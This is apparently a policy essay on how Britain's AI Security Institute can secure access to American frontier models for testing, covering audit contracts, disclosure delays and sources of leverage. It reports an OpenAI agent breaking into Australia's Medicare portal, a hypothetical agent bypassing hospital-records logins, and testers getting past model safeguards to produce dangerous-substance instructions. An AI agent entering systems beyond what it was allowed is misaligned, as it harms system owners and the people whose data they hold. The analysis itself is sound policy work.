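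A shared review is useful only if the countries relying on it can see enough of the evidence. The public version of METR's November review was too heavily redacted for that. Delays can be as serious as redactions. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible when publication would help an attacker, but an affected government may need to know about the problem before the public does.

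### A weakness in British hospitals

In a hypothetical case, an American non-profit working inside an American developer is studying an agent that the company uses only internally. The auditor discovers that the agent can reliably get past the login system of a patient-records program used by most British hospitals and hardly any American ones. Nobody has attacked a hospital yet. The auditor's contract forbids it to tell anyone outside the company about results on internal models.

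The limit on publication in this invented contract resembles one that Transluce accepted at OpenAI. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Its public account of the terms does not make clear whether it could privately warn a government, which the invented contract forbids.

| Who learns of the weakness | When | Duty to tell them |
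|---|---|---|
| The developer | Within days | The auditor's contract |
| The developer's board committee | When the auditor delivers its full report, perhaps six weeks later, or sooner if it raises a dispute | The auditor's contract |
| The company that makes the records program | When the developer decides to tell it | The developer's own policy, if it has one |
| The US government | If the developer tells it | Unclear, because no incident has happened |
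| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | If the developer, the program's maker or the US government tells it | No specific duty on the developer or the auditor |
| British hospitals | After a warning from the NCSC or the program's maker | Depends on their contracts with the maker |
| The public | Possibly never | None |

The developer would have good reasons to speak up, since it gains nothing from an attack on a hospital and would look terrible if one happened after it had kept quiet. OpenAI's policy on disclosing other companies' vulnerabilities allows it to inform national computer emergency teams, the American cyber security agency and similar bodies abroad, even without the software maker's consent. But the policy allows this only in certain circumstances, does not require it, and sets no strict timetable for publication. A developer in the invented case could warn the NCSC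 the next day, or spend weeks confirming the result and consulting lawyers about how much to reveal about an unreleased model.

American rules would not fill the gap. The administration's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, but a weakness found in a controlled test may not count as one. Even under the proposed FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier's urgent warning would go to the US Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could pass it to the British government, and probably would if lives were at stake, but the bill would not require this.

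The auditor could urge the developer to warn Britain, and could take the matter to the board committee. If both refused, it could break the contract, but it would risk a lawsuit and losing access to the next model. It could also state publicly that restrictions had affected its report, as Transluce and Apollo are free to do at OpenAI. Readers would then know that something was missing, but hospitals still would not know which program to fix.

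Australia's experience suggests how long a warning can take even when no auditor's contract blocks it. An OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal on 18 June, and OpenAI says it became aware of this in August. The company told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, by emailing a public mailbox that researchers use to report possible vulnerabilities, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agency that runs the portal took another five days to report the break-in properly to Australia's cyber security centre. The prime minister learned of it the following weekend.

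OpenAI therefore knew for 10 to 40 days before it told Australia, depending on when in August it found out. The longer delay came before that, when neither side noticed the break-in for at least six weeks. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, criticised OpenAI for taking so long, but also said that investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the break-in. An audit agreement would not have fixed the government's failure to detect it. Researchers at the University of Surrey advise mid-sized countries to keep spending on basic security because it still does much to prevent attacks.

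The auditor's nationality makes little difference in the hospital case. If a British auditor had worked under the same contract, every row of the table would be the same. If AISI had found the weakness, it could have told the NCSC that day, provided that its agreement with the developer allowed it, but it might never have seen an agent that the company used only internally. If the American auditor's contract had let it warn the cyber agency of any affected country, the NCSC could have known within days.

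### Which version of the conclusion survives

The conclusion is too strong. An ally with no institute can learn a lot from published audits about what leading models can do, and can hire someone to test those on sale. But it cannot count on hearing in time about a danger that mainly affects its own country, especially if the danger comes from a model it cannot obtain. It will also struggle to decide how far to trust an audit when the developer has removed the evidence.

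American auditors do little to weaken allied governments. The weakness comes mostly from the contracts the auditors work under, developers' control of unreleased models and Washington's power to intervene. But a government does weaken itself if it treats American audits as a reason not to employ anyone who can question them. The Bennett School sees a similar risk in Britain's partnerships with AI companies, which it describes as agreements for access that do little to build domestic capability.

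A government cannot secure access just by employing good scientists, as AISI found in September. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had warned in July that using Britain's scientific strengths "may not be sufficient" to get reliable access to certain technologies, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'*. Expertise lets an ally ask its own questions and recognise a poor answer, but a developer or the US government can still refuse to let that ally examine the model.

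## What gives a country leverage over access

A state has leverage over a developer or a foreign government when the other side would gain something it wants by granting access or lose something it values by refusing. In September 2026 AISI had the capacity to test Claude Mythos 5.1 but no way to get access to it. Britain had goodwill, because Anthropic had shared earlier models and Britain and the United States are close allies, but goodwill is easy to set aside when something more pressing comes up. Legal authority is a right to demand access, and it gives a state leverage only if the developer would lose more by breaking the law than by obeying it. A British testing law with a maximum fine of £10,000 would give the government that right but almost no leverage.

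The US government can overrule a developer that is willing to share access, so Britain needs influence over both. Suppose, using invented shares, that a developer earns 4% of its revenue in Britain and 15% in the EU. If Britain closed its market for a year, the developer would lose 4% of its annual revenue. If the US government shut down all the developer's products worldwide for 18 days, the length of the June restriction on Fable 5, it would lose 18/365 ≈ 5%. Faced with both threats, the developer would comply with the US. Losing the EU market for a year would cost it about three times as much as the shutdown, although an angry US government could do far more damage than that. Britain is probably too small to win such a contest by threatening to close its market.

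### Where leverage comes from

Britain has relied mostly on its skill in testing models. AISI finds weaknesses before criminals do, charges the developer nothing, and lends some credibility to a launch. Speaking as technology secretary in April, Kendall (2026, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*) said that true leverage requires a country to be "an indispensable partner", and cited AISI's test of Mythos Preview as a British strength. Many other countries wanted to learn from that work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). But AISI is not indispensable, because METR, Apollo and CAISI can do much of what it does for a developer. A developer can also ignore AISI's findings. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, one peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos, including some that could produce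 instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release anyway.

Classified knowledge is harder to replace, because no developer can hire a private firm to explain what British intelligence knows about a foreign weapons programme. But American agencies know much of the same material and are closer to the developers. Classified knowledge therefore gives Britain the most leverage where its agencies know something that American ones do not, and outsiders cannot tell how often that happens.

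A state can also make testing a condition of selling a model on its territory. Anthropic never offered Mythos 5.1 in Britain, but Fable 5.1, a more restricted version of the same underlying model, was on general sale. A law could therefore have required Anthropic to give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before selling Fable 5.1. Anthropic would then have had to choose between defying the White House and leaving the British market.

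Public procurement works in a similar way on a smaller scale, usually without a new law. A ministry could refuse to buy any model that AISI had not tested. Britain's existing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and Nvidia are non-binding, as the University of Cambridge's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025) points out, whereas a clause in a public contract would bind the supplier. The Cambridge researchers want to use procurement for a different purpose, to give British AI companies a reliable first customer. They also observe that ministers neglect competition policy when it seems to threaten foreign investment. The same worry would make it just as hard for ministers to refuse OpenAI a contract.

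Data centres give Britain less leverage than their size suggests, because foreign companies control most of them. The government could delay planning permission or electricity connections for new sites, but a company can build in another country. Any dispute would first hurt the British hospitals and businesses that use the existing servers.

A position in the supply chain can give a country much stronger leverage. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes the machines needed to produce advanced chips, and Taiwan has the chipmaker TSMC. Tom Milton thinks Britain has no particular leverage of this kind. Kendall was more hopeful, citing the chip designer Arm, whose processor designs are in almost every smartphone. But the Japanese company SoftBank owns most of Arm, and a British ban on licensing its designs to Americans would badly hurt Arm, one of Britain's best technology companies.

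On 15 November, Britain also signed a declaration with the United States and eight other countries, promising to cooperate on protecting AI supply chains (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). The signatories want to keep sensitive technology from "hostile actors" and to coordinate against economic coercion, so Britain could hardly use a supply-chain threat against the country that organised the pact. One of the five proposed working groups covers AI security and resilience, and would be a sensible place to ask for guaranteed access for testers.

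Allies can also threaten to take their business elsewhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in the national security publication Lawfare, argue that American export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) recounts that Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States might deny others its GPS signal. Washington has a commercial reason not to push allies into building their own AI in the same way. But Europe began planning Galileo in the 1990s and offered the first services only in 2016, so a threat to build an alternative does little for a tester who needs a model this month.

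### The proposals for Britain

The table applies the same test to each of the main proposals and to the legal and commercial conditions described above. The verdicts and dates are rough judgements.

| Proposal | Would AISI have kept access in September 2026? | Main cost | Earliest plausible date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national strategy for technology sovereignty | No | Officials' time; may reveal weaknesses | Mid-2027 |
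| An access guarantee between governments | Probably, if it covered unreleased models and Washington kept to it | Concessions to the United States | 2027 |
| American models on British-controlled servers | Only to models already delivered | Secure computers; a greater risk of theft | 2027 or later |
| Investment in verification technology | No | About £10 million to start | First experiments in 2027 |
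| A G20 agreement | Only if it covered testing by governments and the United States signed | Diplomatic effort | November 2027 |
| AISI testing as a condition of public contracts | Unlikely while the White House objected | Fewer suppliers, and later or dearer services | Within months, for new contracts |
| Compulsory testing before sale | Possibly, through Fable 5.1 | Delayed products; retaliation | Late 2027 |
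| A group of countries building its own frontier models | No | Many billions of pounds | The 2030s |

Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Science diplomacy* on 7 July 2026. Ministers had treated sovereignty as leverage, meaning that Britain could count a capability as its own without owning every layer of the technology. The committee thought the restrictions on Anthropic's models exposed the shortcomings of this idea, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*. Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty* reported that the committee wants the government to define technology sovereignty and explain how it will balance domestic capability, dependence on trusted partners and wider alliances. Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, told MPs that the government should also identify its key dependencies and use them to guide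 investment and procurement, according to the record in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026).

This is good advice for choosing a policy, but a strategy document would not have persuaded Anthropic or the White House. The committee's inquiry also focused on health and life sciences, quantum technology and space, and the committee offered no specific plan for AISI.

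The previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, refused to publish a list of technologies that needed British investment because it would show hostile actors where Britain was vulnerable. The committee replied that secrecy was unlikely to be hiding anything from Russia or China and was keeping British companies uninformed, Times Higher Education reported. This reply does not address negotiations with allies such as the United States, where a public list of what Britain cannot do without would show the Americans where to apply pressure. The committee's alternative, sharing the details in confidence with Parliament's intelligence committee, would avoid this problem but leave companies little better informed.

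The Surrey paper, by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, comes closest to a remedy for what happened in September. It proposes that Britain negotiate access with the American government instead of relying on commercial contracts, because in June a government order overrode every contract Anthropic had with its foreign customers. For AISI, a useful guarantee would name the institute, cover models before release, and limit how long American reviewers could keep a model to themselves. A limit of, say, 14 days would have helped in September even without a court to enforce it, because Britain could have complained of a broken promise on the fifteenth day. As it was, nobody outside the two governments knew whether any promise had been made.

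The US government would want something in return and would probably insist on a national security exception. Onwurah gave Parliament an example of the concessions such bargains involve. Britain's pharmaceutical agreement with the United States secured tariff exemptions, but appears to have involved significant commitments on matters such as NHS spending and medicine prices.

Promises of access can be broken, as Britain found with nuclear weapons. In 1946 Congress passed a law that ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, despite wartime agreements between the two countries' leaders to continue it. In 1957 Britain first tested a hydrogen bomb, which gave it something to contribute, and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, which gave Washington a new reason to want allies. The United States signed a lasting agreement with Britain the next year. AISI's expertise might also give Britain something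 to offer in a negotiation over AI, though it is a much smaller asset than a hydrogen bomb.

Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend running frontier AI locally, to protect Britain from a "foreign kill switch". They think a country of Britain's size cannot compete head-on with the American and Chinese developers. If a closed model ran on servers that Britain controlled, the developer could not turn it off remotely. AISI might then have kept using Mythos 5 during the June restriction, but it would still have had no copy of Mythos 5.1 in September. The developer would also have to trust Britain with the weights, and would probably need permission to send them abroad from the US government, whose restrictions Britain was trying to guard against.

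Open-weight models can be used without the developer's consent, but Woodward and Rogoyski see a political risk in relying on them too. The United States has reportedly considered restricting its own use of Chinese open models. If it asked allies to do the same, the US government would control both Britain's main supply of models and its fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski also suggest listing the loss of frontier AI on the national risk register and continuing to invest in talent and basic security. These steps would not secure a model for AISI, but good basic security reduces the damage from not having one. Narayan said in October that a government monitoring service had cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*.

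Milton wants Britain to invest in verification technology, which lets outsiders check claims about AI development. It might confirm, for example, that a data centre is running the model its owner says it is, or that its chips are answering customers' questions rather than secretly training a new model. Countries would need something like this to enforce an agreement to slow AI development, and Milton expects the country that builds it to be included in the negotiations. Milton runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that develops the technology, and acknowledges this interest.

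Milton estimates that about 15 engineers work in the field full-time worldwide and that total spending on it has been less than £15 million. The £10 million project that Milton proposes could pay that many engineers AISI's usual maximum salary of £145,000 for more than four years, before other costs. AISI could begin by trying to disguise a training run from existing prototypes. Britain has some relevant experience, having staged mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites around 1990 to see whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets.

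Research on verification is worth £10 million, but it is a doubtful source of leverage for Britain. Any country that wanted to catch up could spend the same amount. Rivals will trust a verification system only if they can inspect it, which makes it hard for Britain to withhold. The United States would need Britain's help only if it wanted an agreement that needed verifying.

### The honest broker plan

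Burnham, the British prime minister, wants that agreement. At the United Nations on 22 September, he offered Britain as an "honest broker" and promised to put AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. He wanted a single set of global principles and standards that would provide the necessary "transparency and access", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. His model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups agreed principles that each country then put into practice, as ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reported.

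By 30 November the plan, now called the Manchester Compact, had four parts. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists them as human control of AI systems, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent assessment of how well companies manage those risks, and benefits for the public. AISI is to propose technical standards. The leaders would sign the compact at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, almost 15 months after AISI first went without Mythos 5.1. Independent assessment would not necessarily help AISI either, because an American company could hire an American auditor to do it.

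The larger difficulty is that the G20 works by consensus, as The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* notes, and the United States opposes much of what Burnham wants. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that American officials secured support in September for the Carolina Principles, which ask G20 countries not to create new bodies to regulate AI and to consider the cost of delaying new products. Trump wrote that month that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In 2008, by contrast, the American government wanted help with a crisis that was already hurting it.

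Few people know what form the compact will take, according to a Politico analysis retold in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Burnham may start private talks rather than make a significant move when Britain takes over the presidency this month. One senior figure familiar with the discussions said the likely approach was close to a coalition of the willing. Such a coalition could act without Washington's consent, but it would have no American promise on access.

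Countries could gain leverage by acting together. If Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea all required the same test before a model could be sold, a developer would lose four markets by refusing, and could satisfy all four countries with one test. The University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* describes a more ambitious plan, in which Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea would develop advanced AI through a consortium like CERN or the aircraft maker Airbus. That might eventually end their dependence on American models, but it could take decades. Airbus, founded in 1970, did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003.

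Britain has been reluctant to join such groups when the United States stays out. That September, 22 countries adopted a declaration on frontier AI safety proposed by Finland and Norway, but Britain and the United States did not. A person familiar with the government's thinking said the government feared that signing formal agreements could alienate the White House, according to another Politico analysis, carried in Mitk.am's *Թրամփի պատճառով Բերնհեմի՝ արհեստական բանականության (ԱԲ) ոլորտին առնչվող ծրագրերն արդեն իսկ խաթարվել* (2026). That fear makes Britain less convincing to everyone else as an honest broker, because both sides need to believe that a broker might disagree with them.

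### Brussels and London

The EU relies on a market of about 450 million people and on binding rules, while Britain relies on expertise and voluntary agreement. So far the British approach has produced more testing. In 2026 AISI tested at least eight closed American models, including four from Anthropic (Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5), three from OpenAI (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) and one from Google (Gemini 4 Argon). It also tested three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3. The full list may be longer, because Narayan told Parliament in January that the government gives no running commentary on what AISI is testing.

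The EU's known record is much shorter. Its cyber security agency got access to Mythos 5 after a three-month wait, and the AI Office appears not to have announced an evaluation of any named frontier model under the powers it gained in August. Those powers did not get the EU access to Mythos 5.1 at launch.

Law can also give governments leverage over access. The EU's powers were only a month old in September, but the Code of Practice has already led several developers to promise outside testing that does not depend on a good relationship with Brussels. A developer can stop cooperating with AISI without legal consequences, but not with the AI Office. The EU still has leverage it has not used, while Britain has already used most of its own.

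Neither has shown that it can overcome an objection from Washington. Under a law, the American government at least has to interfere openly, because the developer must explain why it is breaking the rules. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had to give Britain an explanation in September.

The two approaches could also support each other, because the AI Office has the right to appoint outside experts and AISI has more experience testing frontier models than almost any other public body. An agreement would give AISI a legal route to some models and give the AI Office experienced testers. But it would also tie Britain to a regulator that American politicians dislike, and AISI appeals to developers partly because, as NDTV Profit reported, it plays a different political role from Brussels.

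### What using leverage would cost

Conditions on market entry can delay products that people want. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU months after the American launch, and had blamed the EU's competition rules for the delay. If AISI took 20 working days (28 calendar days) to test each model and began only when the developer was ready to sell, Britain would have waited for Fable 5 for a third of the 84 days between its release and that of Fable 5.1. Hospitals and companies defending their networks would lose that time too. Most of the delay would disappear if developers supplied their models earlier, as they have usually done. A law could also let a model go on sale if AISI missed its deadline.

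Retaliation is a more serious danger. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax within days. A British law that blocked the sale of American models could provoke the same reaction, and the United States could also cut AISI off completely. Britain offers things that Washington values, including intelligence and military bases, but it depends on that cooperation at least as much as the Americans do, so a threat to end it over one AI model would not be believable.

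States that test together share costs and bargaining power, but also risks. If each of ten institutes had an independent 1% chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% (1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>). A developer might reasonably refuse to send a model without safeguards to all ten. Agencies that share intelligence usually forbid the recipient to pass it on, so the British could not bring their most useful secrets into every joint test.

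Partners may also have commercial interests. France wants its own developer, Mistral, to succeed, and Canada has Cohere. Britain is investing £500 million in domestic AI companies, including Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, one of the key architects of DeepMind. An American developer could fear that what its testers learned would reach a competitor. One institute could hold the model and run the others' tests, which would limit leaks and commercial spying, but the others would have to trust its results.

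The remaining option is to rely on the relationship with Washington. Asked about AISI's access in October, Narayan said that the relationship was long-standing and built on trust, according to The Indian Express. The case for this is reasonable. Lobbying got AISI testing the latest models again by 12 October, sooner than any other proposal could have, and with no publicly known concession. At the G7 summit in June, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition on AI (The Next Web, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). A country inside that coalition would probably get more access than one that had spent the year threatening American companies.

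But the relationship was just as close when AISI lost access. On 22 September, Burnham told the United Nations that AISI was working side by side with the United States, and announced a new partnership with Washington to protect critical infrastructure. Two days later, Politico reported the White House request. Chatham House's *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* recommends cooperating cordially with the United States while being ready to differ when interests clash. For AISI, that would mean asking now for a written limit on delays, while access is working and the request does not look like a complaint.
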